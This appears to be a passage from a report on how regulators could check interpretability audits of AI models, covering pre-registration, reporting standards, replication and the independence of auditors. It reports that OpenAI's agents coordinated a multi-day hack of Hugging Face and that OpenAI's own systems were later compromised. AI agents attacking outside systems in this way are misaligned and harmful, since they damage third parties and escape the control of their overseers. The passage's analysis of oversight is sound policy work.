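A regulator would first need to know what the auditors were looking for. Auditors should name the flaw, the method and the result that would count as a failure before they examine the model. Otherwise, they could try many probes and thresholds and report only the most reassuring result. They should also say which version of the model and which situations they tested, because finding no flaw in short English conversations is little evidence about an agent that works unsupervised for a day.

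Interpretability could learn from standards in other fields. Lan and colleagues mention MIAME, which sets out what biologists must report about certain gene experiments so that others can interpret and repeat them, and GRADE, which rates the certainty of medical evidence. A similar standard for internal audits could require auditors to report how often they catch planted flaws, how often they raise false alarms on ordinary models, and what the same analysis finds in a network with random weights. Lan and colleagues warn against adopting or trusting an auditing system before testing and refining it in practice.

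A second team should then repeat the audit on the same version of the model. If it reused the first team's dictionary and labels, it would mostly be checking the first team's calculations. Training a new dictionary would be a stronger check, since two dictionaries trained on the same data can differ in most of their latents. If the two teams disagreed, researchers don't yet have a settled way to decide which is right, so a regulator would need a rule, such as treating the model as not yet cleared.

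Independence is harder to arrange. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that developers acted as gatekeepers, which let them favour research that matched their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. Anthropic's current policy only partly addresses this, because the company still selects the candidates for outside review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has to approve them.

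An outside investigation can be narrow when the developer sets its terms, as one at OpenAI was. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, over several days. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to their account, reposted by beSpacific (2026), they focused mostly on one week of the agents' activity. Their scope excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation.

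The investigators said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they noted. Readers can therefore reasonably trust their findings about that week, but can't infer much about the periods and systems they didn't examine. METR had asked for much more in its general proposal for such investigations. The Decoder reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run all the models involved, reconstruct what happened from complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. This work could take weeks or months.

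METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should make it less dependent on any one source of income. But it still needs developers to give it access to their models, and a company that disliked its findings could refuse next time. The Commission's power to request access and appoint its own experts avoids this problem, at least for models on the EU market, because an evaluator with a legal right of access could publish an unwelcome result without losing the chance to examine the next model.
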